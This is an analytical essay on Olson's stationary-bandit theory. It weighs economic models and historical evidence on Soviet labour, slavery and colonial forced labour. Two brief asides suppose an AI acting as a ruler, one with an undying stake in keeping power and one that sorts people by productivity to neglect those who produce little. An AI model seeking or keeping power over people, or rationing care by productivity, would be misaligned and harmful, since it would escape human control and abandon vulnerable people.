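Olson could reply that armies cost money. A ruler who wants tanks has the same reason to keep his economy productive as one who wants palaces, and a patient ruler will build steelworks before tanks. Olson credited Stalin with a new method of extraction that let communist regimes take a larger share of output than any other regime had, and he used it to explain how the Soviet Union became a superpower. The model can include such a ruler, but that is little reassurance about how his subjects will fare.

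To refute Olson, Cowen needs a ruler who would give up output for more power. Mao is a better example than a merely warlike ruler would be. In 1966, his seventeenth year in power, he launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against rivals and suspected opponents that closed schools and disrupted industry. By the standards of the coup records, he was fairly secure. Olson's defenders can reply that such rulers are exceptional and that the average autocrat behaves better the longer he rules. But the 1996 study can't show how exceptional they are, because it left out most of the countries likely to have had them.

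### When growth threatens the ruler

Cowen adds that a stationary bandit may resist liberalisation more fiercely than a roving one because he has more to lose, and may fear that a richer and freer society will overthrow him. Robinson (2001) models this fear in *When is a State Predatory?* A group in power receives a share s of output and pays for infrastructure, such as roads, which raises output but also makes it easier for outsiders to organise. Every unit spent on infrastructure increases the chance that the outsiders will take over, and if they do, the two groups swap places.

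When s is small, nobody wants to replace the rulers, since whoever is in power has to pay for the infrastructure. In that range a larger share makes the rulers invest more, as Olson said. Above a threshold somewhat higher than one half, the outsiders want power, and the reciprocal rule acquires another term. The rulers stop spending when

s × (extra output from the last unit) = 1 + d × (added chance of losing power) × (value of being in power rather than out).

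Suppose, using invented numbers, that rulers receive 80% of output. If nobody threatened them, they would spend on infrastructure until the last unit raised output by 1.25. Now suppose that being in power is worth an extra 10 a year, that whoever holds power has a 5% chance of losing it in any year, and that each further unit of infrastructure adds one percentage point to that chance. Rulers with a discount factor of 0.95 value being in power at 69 more than being out, and they stop when the last unit raises output by 2.07. Very impatient rulers, with a discount factor of 0.5, value it at only 18 more, and they stop when the last unit raises output by 1.36. The patient rulers build less because they care more about the years of power they might lose. By this reasoning, a ruler that never aged, as an AI might not, would have more to lose than any human ruler.

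Above the threshold, a larger share gives rulers more of the benefit of investment but also more to lose if they lose power. Robinson finds that the fear of losing power is more likely to outweigh the benefit in an unstable country with plentiful natural resources and little education. Oil makes power worth keeping even without investment, and uneducated workers gain less from a new road. He offers this as a reason why rulers promoted development in East Asia but often failed to in Africa. He also considers whether rulers might buy off their opponents, or whether prosperity might make rulers safer, and finds that they generally underinvest anyway.

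His basic model leaves out one benefit of patience. Infrastructure in the model lasts for a single period and pays off within it, so patient rulers gain no more from it than impatient ones, and patience can only increase their fear. A real road carries taxable goods for decades, and a patient ruler values that later revenue.

*A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024) models infrastructure as durable and as a source of skilled jobs. Parents educate their children to compete for these jobs, and educated citizens are more likely to want democracy and to join an uprising. A dictator in a poor country invests because few people threaten him and he wants the future revenue. As the middle class grows, he invests less and takes more for himself. Under these conditions, Park finds that a dictator who looks further ahead settles for a less developed economy, contrary to Olson. If the middle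 class is no threat and investment pays well, the economy keeps growing.

Park's example is the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee, who governed efficiently in his early years but, on this account, worse in every respect after he changed the constitution in 1972 to secure long-term rule. The example is only partly convincing because, although South Korea did become more repressive, its economy kept growing fast through most of the 1970s.

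Both models assume that development makes a ruler easier to overthrow, which economists dispute. Park cites some studies in which growth made autocracies less stable and others that found no causal link between income and democracy. Olson's doubts about popular rebellion also count against this assumption. If he is right, a ruler has little reason to fear schools and roads, but may fear them anyway. The 1996 results don't settle whether rulers do, because a ruler can protect the property of existing mill owners while refusing to build a school.

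### A ruler who is too strong

In the worked example, people knew the autocrat's 50% tax rate when they decided how much to produce. Acemoglu assumes instead that the ruler sets the tax after people have worked and invested. By then a higher rate can't discourage them, so he takes all he can, and people who foresee this work and invest less from the start. This is the same problem as with the promise not to confiscate, but it arises every year.

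In Acemoglu's model, people can hide their output from the tax collector, but they lose part of it by doing so. If hiding wastes 30%, nobody will pay a tax above 30%, so the ruler charges 30%. The more output hiding wastes, the stronger the ruler. The society in the worked example could produce 20√G when taxes discouraged nobody. The table applies Acemoglu's assumption to that society, ignoring any delay between spending on public goods and collecting the extra taxes.

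| Most the ruler can take | Public goods | National income | Kept by the ruler | Kept by the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 9.0 | 0.23 | 8.6 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 28.1 | 3.5 | 21.1 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

People do best under a ruler of moderate strength. A ruler who can take only 5% of output has almost no reason to provide public goods, so the country is poor. A ruler who can take 90% ruins the country and ends up with far less for himself than if he had been limited to 50%.

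Acemoglu finds the same pattern with political strength. Rulers who are easy to replace tax little and invest little in public goods, while those who are hard to replace tax too much. This is a problem for Olson's argument, because a ruler needs a secure hold on power to have a long horizon, and in Acemoglu's model that security removes the limit on his taxes.

A very strong ruler may not tax heavily. Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, point out that China under the Qing dynasty was much more absolutist than Western Europe, and its rulers had stronger rights over property and people, but it collected relatively little tax. Olson's side can also reply that a patient ruler will hold back this year if he expects people to respond to a heavy tax by working less for years afterwards. Robinson also mentions the possibility that a dictator who cares enough about the future will want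 a reputation for holding back.

Acemoglu describes an arrangement that works partly this way, which he calls a consensually strong state. Citizens can easily replace the ruler but let him tax heavily as long as he spends enough of the money on public goods. This requires patience on both sides and some trust in politicians. He thinks it fits the rich democracies best, which would help explain why their governments tax so much. Patience helps people in this case, but only because they can dismiss the ruler.

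### Whether people would be better off with no ruler

A ruler who overtaxes may be worse than bandits. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) show that when the rulers of a primitive state extort taxes for their own ends, output and popular welfare can both be lower than under organised banditry or anarchy. A weak state still emerging from banditry can also do harm, and a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad.

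The worked example assumes Olson's conclusion that people are better off under an autocrat than without a ruler, because nobody in it produces anything without public goods. Suppose instead that people without a ruler produced 15 and lost a tenth of it to thieves, keeping 13.5. An autocrat who protects them from thieves raises output to 25 but takes half, leaving them 12.5, so they are worse off in a richer country. Moselle and Polak similarly find that a ruler's ability to provide protection can reduce people's welfare once he has adjusted the tax.

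This result depends on bandits taking fairly little, or on a state being much better than bandits at finding what people have. Grossman, in *Make us a king*, reaches the opposite result in a model where people choose between producing and preying on others. If predation is effective enough, everyone, including would-be predators, is better off with a king who protects producers, even though he serves only a ruling elite. Both results can be right, for different places. According to *Anarchy and Development*, the poorest countries often have to choose between a predatory government and none, and many predatory governments do their citizens more harm than good.

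In the Congolese villages Sánchez de la Sierra studied, people were no better off under the external groups than with no settled group, but they were not measurably poorer either. This evidence supports Moselle and Polak's doubts about the benefits of such rule more than it supports their most pessimistic result.

Moselle and Polak also argue that a state of this kind provides the public goods that increase its revenue, which may not be the ones that increase welfare. A ruler would pay for a road from the mine to the port, and perhaps for a census of taxpayers. The villagers might prefer a clinic for people too old to work, but it would bring him no revenue.

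## What a stake in output leaves out

Olson compared the settled ruler to a rancher. A rancher fences out wolves, digs a well in a dry year and calls a vet to a sick calf because he expects to sell the animals or their milk. He has no such reason to look after a cow that can no longer calve, and he usually sends her to slaughter.

A ruler has the same kind of reason to look after the people he taxes as a livestock owner has to look after his animals, though he doesn't sell his subjects for meat. Olson's bandit forbids murder and maiming because the victims would otherwise pay him tax. That is a good reason to protect a thirty-year-old farmer, but it gives the bandit no reason to protect the farmer's mother, who stopped working years ago, or to forbid a beating from which the farmer recovers by morning.

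The ruler may protect the farmer's mother anyway. A law against all murder is easier to enforce than one that protects only taxpayers, and her son may work badly if he fears for her. Her safety then depends on how the courts work and how much he worries.

### A ruler's two reasons to pay

The following rule, which is this report's own, separates the ruler's interest in output from his interest in his own life. Suppose a measure such as a flood wall would cost him c and raise output by ΔY, of which he receives the share s. It may also benefit him directly, perhaps because his palace stands on the flood plain. Call that benefit v, measured by the most he would pay for it. He pays for the measure when

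s × ΔY + v ≥ c.

Olson's argument concerns the first term, and the second term represents shared vulnerability. If v is zero, the condition becomes the reciprocal rule for a single project, and the ruler pays for the project only if it raises output by at least c/s.

Suppose the ruler receives half of any extra output. A measure that costs him 1 and adds 1.5 to output brings him only 0.75, so he refuses it unless he also gains at least 0.25 from it apart from his share of output. A clinic for people past working age might also cost him 1 but add nothing to output. Even if the patients and their families valued it at 100, he would refuse it unless he gained at least 1 from it himself.

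If the ruler received more than two-thirds of the extra output, he would gain from the measure that adds 1.5. Even if he received all of the extra output, he would have no reason to build the clinic.

Shared vulnerability can give a ruler less reason to look after people than it seems to, because he may be able to protect himself alone. Suppose that cleaning the city's river costs 1 and adds 0.4 to output, of which he receives 0.2. If he has to drink from the river, he may well value clean water at more than the remaining cost of 0.8. But if he can bring water from a hill spring for 0.1, cleaning the river saves him only that 0.1, and he leaves it dirty. Rich rulers can escape bad water, hunger and poor schools quite cheaply, but an epidemic that spreads through the air is harder to avoid.

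The value of v can also be negative. If a measure makes a ruler's life worse or his position less safe, he may refuse it even when it is free and raises output.

### What falls outside the ruler's share

People who will never work again because they are old, severely disabled or incurably ill add nothing to ΔY, so a ruler motivated only by a stake in output spends nothing on them, however patient he is. Children may be worth supporting because they will pay taxes later. Suppose a five-year-old will start work in ten years and then pay 8 a year in tax for forty years. Those payments are worth about 83 today to a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95, but only about 27 to one with a discount factor of 0.90. If it costs 50 to feed and teach her, only the more patient ruler will do it.

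If a weekly day of rest lowers output by 4, a ruler who takes half of output in taxes loses 2. He would allow it only if he gained at least 2 from it in some other way, or if rested people produced enough extra on the other days to make up the loss.

Some harms never reduce output. Dust in a mine may cause a lung disease that appears only after the miners have stopped working. Masks would then not increase the miners' output, so a ruler who cares only about output would not buy them. He would also have no reason to prevent pain, grief or humiliation that leaves people able to work.

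Political freedom may raise output and still be against the ruler's interest. Suppose a free press would add 1 to output by exposing corrupt officials, but would also make the ruler easier to remove, which he counts as a loss of 2. With a half share of output, he would gain 0.5 and lose 2, so he keeps censoring the press. The fear of losing power that Robinson described is also a negative v.

Finally, the ruler's income depends on total output, which he can increase by having more people as well as more productive ones. Suppose that 100 people on a piece of land would produce 10 units each, and that 200 people on the same land would produce 6 each. Total output is 1,000 in the first case and 1,200 in the second. A ruler who takes half would rather have 200 people, although each of them keeps 3 instead of 5. Philosophers disagree about whether a larger population can be better when each person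 is worse off, but the ruler prefers it only because his income rises from 500 to 600.

### A majority that lives under its own policies

In his posthumous last book, *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson repeated his argument that a majority with earnings of its own will tax less than an autocrat. In a review, the political scientist David Woodruff (2001) objects that the argument doesn't require a majority, only a ruling group that earns a large enough share of the country's income. If incomes are unequal enough, a few oligarchs could earn that share, and so in principle could one person. He adds that the families of despots often own businesses, so Olson had no good reason to assume that autocrats live on taxes alone.

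Woodruff is right about s, but a majority and a small clique differ greatly in v. Suppose the clinic for old people costs 1 and is worth 3 to the whole population, spread evenly because everyone will grow old. A ruling majority of 60% gets 1.8 of that value, so it builds the clinic. A clique of 1% gets only 0.03, so it refuses, even if it receives nine-tenths of the country's output.

A majority wants most of the goods in the previous section for itself, because its members get old and ill and want days off. It is also much harder for them than for a king to escape a shared harm. A king can supply his palace from one spring, but six million people who want clean water will probably have to clean the river.

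A majority's v covers only what its own members would suffer. If a disease affects only a minority in a distant province, the majority has little reason to treat it apart from the lost output. The same is true of the super-encompassing group in the worked example, which treated outsiders well only because the flat tax and the public goods affected everyone alike.

Olson expected rights to spread. He argued that a democracy can't last unless opponents of the government have free speech and secure property, and that if even they have these rights, other citizens will too. Woodruff replies that the United States Constitution did nothing to protect the property and contract rights of slaves or married women, so people who design rules can protect one another and leave everyone else out.

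### When making people worse off raises the ruler's take

In the cases so far, the ruler neglects people because he doesn't gain by helping them. He may also gain by making them worse off. McGuire shows how this can happen if the ruler charges each person a fixed sum, regardless of income. An income tax discourages work because it takes part of the pay for every extra hour. A fixed charge stays the same however much people work, so the ruler can raise it without making them less willing to work.

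In McGuire's model, the ruler raises the charge until people are at the lowest level of welfare at which he can stay in power. The charge makes them poorer, so they work longer to make up some of the loss, assuming that people want more leisure as they get richer. Because they work more, roads and other public goods add more to output, and he provides more of them than a benevolent ruler would. He can also raise the charge by whatever a new road adds to output. He therefore receives the whole gain, as if s were 1, and builds every road that is worth its cost, while his people stay at that minimum level of welfare.

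McGuire notes that Olson later used a similar idea to help explain the Soviet economy's rapid growth. Stalin had nationalised industry, so the state set most wages and prices. It needed no large income tax, because it could pay workers much less than their output was worth and keep the difference, which economists call an implicit tax. Olson wanted to explain why people worked hard when the state kept so much of what they produced.

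His answer was that the state took a great deal from people's ordinary work and very little from their extra work. In the factories, Woodruff writes, basic wages bought little because subsistence goods were expensive, so workers had to produce a good deal just to live. The state paid them by the piece and took a smaller part of what they produced beyond that point. Higgs (2001), also reviewing *Power and Prosperity*, lists other rewards for extra effort, including bonuses, better consumer goods and access to housing. Farmers had to deliver a fixed quota to the state, but they could put their remaining effort into small plots of their own.

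The state could take even more from skilled workers. According to The Mises Review's *New Light on Socialism* (2000), Olson thought the state could set the basic wage for a skilled job almost as low as the wage for an unskilled one. Able people would still take the skilled job, because they could produce more in their extra hours and keep most of that output.

In an example with invented numbers, a worker produces 10 an hour. He values his free time, so he will work his first hour only for at least 1, his second for at least 2, and so on. If the state takes half of everything, he earns 5 an hour and works five hours. Suppose instead that the state pays a fixed basic wage for the first eight hours, lets him keep everything he produces after that, and gives nothing to anyone who refuses the job. The ninth and tenth hours each pay 10, and he would work them for 9 and 10, so he works both and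 then stops.

| What the worker receives | Hours worked | Output | Taken by the state | Worker's pay | Pay minus the value of free time given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything he produces | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| A basic wage of 45, then 10 an hour | 10 | 100 | 35 | 65 | 10 |
| A basic wage of 5, then 10 an hour | 10 | 100 | 75 | 25 | −30 |

With a basic wage of 45, the worker is just as well off as under the 50% tax, and the state collects 10 more. The state could share this gain with him and still collect more than it did under the tax. But the size of the basic wage doesn't affect whether he works the ninth and tenth hours, so a ruler who wants revenue cuts it. At a basic wage of 5, the worker can buy the same amount as under the 50% tax, but he works twice as long for it and the state collects three times as much.

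The worker loses more than he gains in the last row, but he accepts because the state is the only employer and he has to eat. Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson Is Now Online* describes a second effect that the example leaves out. Poorer people take less leisure, so low basic wages make them work longer even apart from the bonuses. McGuire's fixed charge has the same effect.

Under Olson's 50% tax, people keep half of what they produce only because the ruler has to tax every hour at the same rate. Once he can tax different hours at different rates, he can get the same work while leaving them less.

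### How well the Soviet case fits

According to Gregory and Harrison, Stalin moved nearly 30% of Soviet national product from private consumption to investment and government purchases between 1928 and 1937, and the investment rate doubled. They say the archives show that he was obsessed with accumulation, which fits a ruler who values future output.

Reviewers disagree about how much Olson explained. Woodruff, who is scathing about most of the book, calls the account of Stalin one of its best parts and finds it convincing, though not new to anyone familiar with Soviet wages. Higgs thinks the Soviet chapters are badly informed. He argues that centrally planned economies never worked, because planners who set prices arbitrarily can't know what anything is worth. He credits part of the country's military strength to Russians' patriotism and sacrifices in the years around the Second World War.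 Higgs may well be right about how useful the output was, but the state could still get people to work long hours for little pay.

Stalin may also have been less calculating than Olson's bandit. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Paul Gregory tested Stalin's decisions against Olson's model and another theory of dictatorship. Gregory concluded that the decisions were often not economically rational and instead served political aims, including ideological goals and power over opponents. The wage system could have raised revenue whatever Stalin's reasons for keeping it, but his record is weak evidence that he chose policies for how much they would raise.

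Fear was probably important too. VoxEU's *Stalin's No Shirking Condition* describes a model in which the threat of the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps, keeps wages down. To use invented figures, suppose that a worker gains 1 by slacking and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. He works properly only if his job is worth at least 10 more to him than whatever happens when he is caught. The job therefore has to be worth 30 if he would end up unemployed on a benefit worth 20, but only 15 if he would be sent to a labour camp worth 5 to him. In the model, the wage the state has to pay falls as the camps fill.

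Rewards and camps could have worked together, and neither model shows how much each contributed. The camp model goes further beyond neglect than Olson's. A ruler who underpays workers would not mind if they were happier at the same cost, but one who relies on camps needs the camps to be terrible, because otherwise the state would have to pay everyone more.

Olson called the Soviet method of taxing ordinary work heavily and extra work lightly "morally repugnant", and thought it practically impossible where the same laws apply to everyone. Woodruff thinks the second claim is naive. A tax on food falls hardest on the poor, who have to eat however little they earn, and it takes little from an extra hour's pay. American social security taxes then applied only to the first $80,000 of income. A democracy can therefore write a mild version of the Soviet tax into a general law. Majority voting should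 limit how far it goes, since most people who pay a food tax can vote against it.

### Whether healthy and free people produce more

A defender of Olson can answer much of this by saying that ill, frightened and exhausted people work badly, so a ruler who wants output will look after them. Olson sometimes wrote this way himself. Higgs quotes him as saying that, other things equal, a protection racket brings in more "the better the community is as an environment for business and for living". McGuire's list of productive public investments also includes health and education, as well as roads and courts.

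This reply is often correct. Suppose a vaccine costs 1 a dose and prevents a disease that would have cost 10 in lost output for each worker. A ruler with a share of one-half gains 5 for every 1 he spends, so he vaccinates every worker even if he cares about none of them. He will vaccinate old people too if they can infect workers. A flood wall around a town protects everyone in it, including those who pay no tax. In these cases the ruler protects people who can't work because he can't easily leave them out when he protects the taxpayers.

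People who produce little become less safe as the ruler gets better at telling them apart from those who produce more. He could build a wall around the workshops alone, or treat a non-contagious disease only in people who will return to work. An AI with detailed records of what each person produces could do this more precisely than any king.

Even for workers, the reply shows only that some health care pays. Suppose each visit to a clinic costs 1, and a worker's first visit in a year adds 4 to output, the second 2, the third 1 and the fourth nothing. Suppose each visit also spares the worker pain he would pay 2 to avoid, so all four are worth having. A ruler with a share of one-half gains 2 from the first visit and 1 from the second, so he pays for two. If he received all of the extra output, he would pay for three. He never pays for the fourth, even though a study of the country would correctly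 show that healthier workers produce more.

Good treatment also has to raise output at a lower cost than the alternatives do. In the wage example, the state could get ten hours of work with a basic wage of 45 or 5, and it kept 40 more by paying 5. If the underpaid worker became so tired or hungry that he produced 40 less, the lower wage would bring in no more than the higher one. If he produced only 10 less, the state would still do better with the lower wage.

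A ruler may find out only after many years how much he loses by mistreating people. In Olson's account of the Soviet decline, workers and managers gradually learned to cooperate against the state by agreeing to do less work. By the late 1980s, according to Econlib, enterprises passed on almost nothing to the government. Woodruff doubts Olson's account because ministries were already lobbying effectively under Stalin, so the change was smaller than Olson supposed. If Olson was right, the state did eventually lose revenue because it had squeezed people, but by then Stalin had been dead for more than thirty years.

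A stake in output gives a ruler reason to protect the freedoms that raise output. A patient ruler gains from the investment that secure property brings. Olson thought that lasting property rights needed the same independent courts and respect for individual rights as a lasting democracy, so freedom of speech would have economic value too. Woodruff answers that a state could grant some rights without others, for example by securely protecting private property while forbidding people to argue against it. A ruler who could do that would get the investment without having to tolerate the criticism.

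## How owners with a stake in people's labour have treated them

The villager in southern Italy trusted a king because a king owned the country, while slaveholders in the American South owned the people. They took nearly everything that enslaved people produced beyond the cost of keeping them, and the law also gave them enslaved women's children. A slaveholder's share of any extra output, s in the rule from the last section, was close to 1, and he expected to hold it for life and leave it to his heirs. If a large and lasting stake were enough to protect people, enslaved people should have been protected.

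The law did little to protect enslaved people. Ten Southern states made it a crime to mistreat them, and six required owners to provide suitable food and clothing. But officials rarely enforced these laws, and an enslaved person could not testify against an owner. How enslaved people ate and worked depended mostly on what the owner thought would pay, and on what they could get for themselves.

### Hungry children and well-fed workers

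In 1807 Congress banned the import of enslaved people, but owners and traders could still ship them along the coast from one state to another. To prevent smuggling, captains had to list everyone on board by name, age, sex, height and colour. More than half of the people on the surviving lists landed at New Orleans.

Their heights are evidence of how owners treated them, because a child who goes hungry or falls ill stops growing almost at once. *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood* (2004), by the economist Richard Steckel, uses his fullest collection of these lists, 27,580 of them, which name 146,168 people. The table shows the percentage of modern people of the same age and sex who would be shorter than the average person on the lists.

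| Age | Boys and men | Girls and women |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 to 14 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 15 to 19 | 3.0 | 15.8 |
| 23 to 49 | 16.9 | 24.7 |

Young enslaved children in the United States were shorter than children in the poorest parts of the poorest countries today. Children that short nearly always become very short adults, but these children made up about four inches relative to modern height standards before they stopped growing. In *A Peculiar Population*, Steckel (1986) argued that they caught up because of what owners fed them. Planters recommended giving little meat to children under about ten, the age when field work began, but workers ate remarkably well. One planter observed that a healthy, growing child of ten or more would eat as much as an adult.

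Steckel calculated whether an owner would have gained by feeding the younger children properly. He compared the cost of enough pork to make up the missing protein, at 7 cents a pound, with the value of the extra height the children would have had as adults. Assuming their existing diet supplied half the protein they needed, the owner's return would have been −1.7% a year, so he would have spent more on pork than he ever got back.

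More favourable assumptions change the answer little. If better food had halved the number of children who died, the return would have been −1.1%. If it had let children start work at eight, the return would have been 1.2%. Steckel reached 4.5% by combining a smaller protein shortage, half as many deaths and children starting work at nine. Buying another person returned about 10%, according to an estimate he took from the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman.

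More patient owners would not have treated these children much better. An investment that returns 4.5% a year pays only for an owner with a discount factor above about 0.96, and one that returns −1.7% doesn't pay even for an owner who values the distant future as much as the present. The owner did have a reason to keep a child alive, because she would one day work for him or could be sold, but he could do so while giving her much less food than she needed.

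The teenagers' recovery did not undo the harm. Steckel notes that underfed children have less energy to explore and play and get less attention from adults, which both hold back their mental development. The children's parents could do little about it because the owner controlled the rations. Steckel thinks the result shows how much free children depend on their families to protect them. He also cites a study of American industrial families in the late nineteenth century which suggests that many parents were not very altruistic either, but those parents could at least choose what to feed their children.

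### Whether owners caused the hunger

Coelho and McGuire instead blamed the children's shortness on hookworm, a parasite that people often catch through bare feet on soiled ground. Small children spent the day around the crowded living quarters, while adults went out to the fields. Coelho and McGuire estimated that hookworm accounted for 31% of the children's shortfall in height. Steckel replied that they had overestimated its effect. He argued that if leaving the quarters had made children much healthier, their death rates should have fallen after the age of seven, but the rates hardly changed.

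Even if hookworm mattered as much as Coelho and McGuire thought, it would not excuse the owners. Schneider (2017), in *Children's growth in an adaptive framework*, reports that children received more meat, better clothes, blankets and new shoes when they began field work. Shoes would also have protected a four-year-old from hookworm, but owners started providing them when the child began producing something.

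Schneider's own explanation begins with birth weight. Steckel had estimated that the average enslaved baby weighed 2,320 grams at birth, against a modern standard of 3,380. Schneider doubts this, because babies that small seldom grow into fairly tall adults. He thinks pregnant women, who also worked in the fields, ate reasonably well by the standards of the time. The women on the lists averaged 158.9 centimetres, taller than the English and Irish women whom Britain transported to Australia as convicts.

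On this account, most of the damage happened after birth. Owners' handbooks generally allowed a mother about a month away from work. A mother on a large plantation might then leave her baby in a nursery and return two or three times a day to breastfeed. Many owners gave no weekly ration for children under two, so parents had to feed them from their own rations. Children's catch-up growth began at about three and a half, well before they started field work. By that age, they were building up immunity and helping to feed the household by fishing, trapping and gardening.

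This is an important correction to Steckel, because the children and their parents contributed much to the early improvement. But it supports his broader point about owners. They fed women to keep them fit for field work, and cut short breastfeeding because it interfered with that work.

Critics have also questioned the lists because traders chose whom to ship. If traders picked tall teenagers but were less choosy about small children, the recovery would look larger than it was. Steckel and Ziebarth (2016), in *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, matched shippers' names with those of known or suspected traders and found that the bias was negligible. Pritchett and Freudenberger (2016), in *A Peculiar Sample*, answered that Steckel and Ziebarth had misclassified some shippers and counted too few people as shipped by traders, which would make the bias look smaller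 than it was. Schneider reviewed the dispute and concludes that the true recovery was probably at least as large as Steckel found.

It is harder to know how deliberately owners acted. Some historians have described Southern planters as aristocrats who ran their farms by tradition, and others as paternalists who gave up some profit for the sake of the people they enslaved. Steckel allows that planters may have arrived at their feeding habits by trial and error. Habits that saved money could persist even if planters never calculated a rate of return.

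### What it cost to replace someone

Rees, Komlos and colleagues (2003), in *Optimal food allocation in a slave economy*, model an owner who decides how much to feed a person at each age to maximise his own wealth. In the model, food lets a person work harder now and helps a child grow into a stronger adult. Feeding a field worker raises the owner's income at once, while feeding a small child raises it only years later, so he may gain most by feeding the worker well and the child poorly.

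The model also predicts that owners would feed enslaved people better when cotton became more expensive relative to food, because each hour of work was then worth more. It predicts the same when the price of an enslaved person rose relative to food. That price reflects many future years of work, so a high price makes it worth spending more on a growing child.

Steckel tested both predictions. He built an index of how fast children grew each year by comparing children born in the same year but measured a year apart. Over 39 years, children grew faster about three years after the price of a young enslaved man rose relative to the price of pork. A rise of one standard deviation in this ratio was associated with growth about half a standard deviation faster. The price of cotton made no clear difference once he accounted for the weather. Wet years, which breed parasites and mosquitoes, slowed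 children's growth slightly more than a fall in the price of an enslaved person did.

Steckel concluded that owners adjusted food or work for profit and planned several years ahead. The evidence is modest. He tried several time lags and reported the ones that fitted best, and with 39 yearly figures, smoothed over three years at a time, the fit could be a coincidence. Most of the children he could measure were ten or older, so the test provides little evidence about the small children who were worst fed.

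If he was right, people fared better when they were more expensive. An example with invented numbers shows why the price matters. Suppose an owner can drive a field worker so hard that he produces 20 a year and dies after five years, or give him lighter work and better food, so that he produces 14 a year and lives for twenty years. Whenever a worker dies, the owner buys another.

| Price of another person | Owner's yearly gain from driving people to an early death | Owner's yearly gain from lighter work |
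|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 12 | 12 |
| 60 | 8 | 11 |

Each gain is the year's output minus the price of a replacement divided by the number of years a person survives. If a replacement's price is below 40, the owner makes more by working people to death. This is true even if he intends to run the estate forever, because his stake is in the estate's output, which he can keep collecting from the replacements.

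Sugar planters in the British Caribbean were close to this position while ships kept arriving from Africa. Many relied on newly enslaved captives to replace the people who died, and bought adults rather than bear the cost of raising children. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, the same year as the United States. Some planters who saw the ban coming began to offer mothers lighter work or rewards for children who survived, as the example would predict. But in most of the British sugar colonies, deaths continued to exceed births for years after the ban.

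The heights of enslaved people in the Caribbean also suggest harsher treatment. According to Steckel, enslaved teenagers in Trinidad and St Lucia recovered much less of their lost growth than those in the United States. He suggests several possible reasons, including a poorer diet, heavier work after adolescence, more infections and, especially, mothers' drinking during pregnancy. Schneider thinks Steckel's use of percentiles understates the recovery in the Caribbean, but agrees that recovery was much greater in the United States.

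This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the price of enslaved people on how owners treated them. Cutting cane in the tropics would have been dangerous even if owners couldn't have replaced the workers. The enslaved population of North America was also growing through births before the United States banned the import of enslaved people in 1808, so the ban can't be the only reason for the difference from the Caribbean. The Caribbean record is consistent with the claim that cheap replacement made owners more willing to work people to death, and it gives some reason to doubt that ending the slave trade was enough to stop them.

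A high price could also hurt people, because it gave their owners more reason to sell them, even to a buyer hundreds of miles from their families. Ziebarth and Steckel estimated how many of the people moved west went with professional traders. This matters because, according to the University of Iowa's *Economist's study reveals how badly family bonds were broken by slavery* (2013), people who moved with their owner were less likely to be alone, while those whom traders shipped were probably young men bought away from their families. The lists record a man's height on the day he sailed, and he may well have been taller because his price was higher, but they don't record whom he left behind.

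### Owners who held a place for a long time

An owner who can't easily replace people might still neglect them if he expects to lose them soon. Olson thought a long-term claim would prevent this. The history of colonial labour supports him only partly at best, because a claim can last for centuries without any employer having a lasting interest in a particular worker or village.

The mining mita was a system of forced labour in the Spanish colonies that are now Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, the authorities required certain districts to send a seventh of their working-age men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. The crown had a stake in the mines' output throughout, but the mine owners had each man only for his turn. If he came home injured or sick, the loss fell on his family and on his district, which had to send someone else the next time.

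Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared places just inside the boundary of the mita with places just outside it, a method called regression discontinuity. If the land and people on the two sides were similar before the boundary existed, later differences are probably due to what happened inside it. Dell found that almost two hundred years after the mita ended, households in the former mita districts consume about 25% less, and stunted growth in children is about 6 percentage points more common.

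Part of the reason is who owned the land. According to MIT News, areas outside the mita often had haciendas, large estates with many labourers and secure property rights. In the mita districts the Spanish mostly allowed only smallholders, who had weak rights to their land. Large landowners were better able to lobby for public goods such as roads to market. The mita areas still have fewer roads, and more of their people live by subsistence farming.

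This is one of the better pieces of evidence for Olson. A landowner whose estate produced a large part of the local harvest had an encompassing interest in the area, and he could expect to still own the land when the road was finished. But Dell compares two kinds of place that both had harsh rulers, and her outcomes date from long after the landowners' time. Her results don't show that landowners treated their labourers kindly, and they may not have.

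From the 1830s, the Dutch colonial government in Java forced villages around its new sugar factories to grow cane. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared villages just inside a factory's catchment area with villages just outside. Those inside had more village-owned land, more schools and much better-educated people, both in the past and today. Dell and Olken suggest that what colonisers set up to make production easier can keep promoting economic activity long after they have left.

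The study does not show that the villagers benefited at the time. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken says the paper doesn't argue that Dutch rule was a net good for people then. A villager forced to cut cane in the 1840s gained nothing from the school his great-grandchildren attended. Studies that measure an owner's conduct by the wealth of a place a century later generally share this weakness, because an owner can treat the people who build roads and factories badly and still leave something useful behind.

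People in the Congo got neither good treatment nor useful buildings. Lowes and Montero write in a summary for VoxEU that King Leopold II of Belgium negotiated the creation of the Congo Free State in 1885 as his personal colony. He was as clearly its owner as any ruler could be. He granted large areas in the north to private companies, which forced villagers to collect rubber.

The borders of these concessions were arbitrary, so *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) compares people on either side of them. Those inside now have worse education and health and less wealth. The companies had ruled through village chiefs and used a great deal of violence. Chiefs there still provide fewer public goods, and they are less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited the post. However, people inside the former concessions are also more trusting, more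 cohesive and more willing to share income.

The crops may explain much of the difference between Java and the Congo. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so the Dutch needed a factory close to the fields, a way to transport the sugar, and villages that could supply cane every year. Rubber grew wild in the Congo, where villagers gathered it from forest vines, and a company needed little more than armed men and somewhere to weigh it. Once the vines near a village were exhausted, the company had little reason to care what happened to the people there. Two cases can't establish this explanation, but it agrees with what Sánchez de la Sierra found in eastern Congo a century later, where armed groups built an administration only when they needed one to collect taxes.

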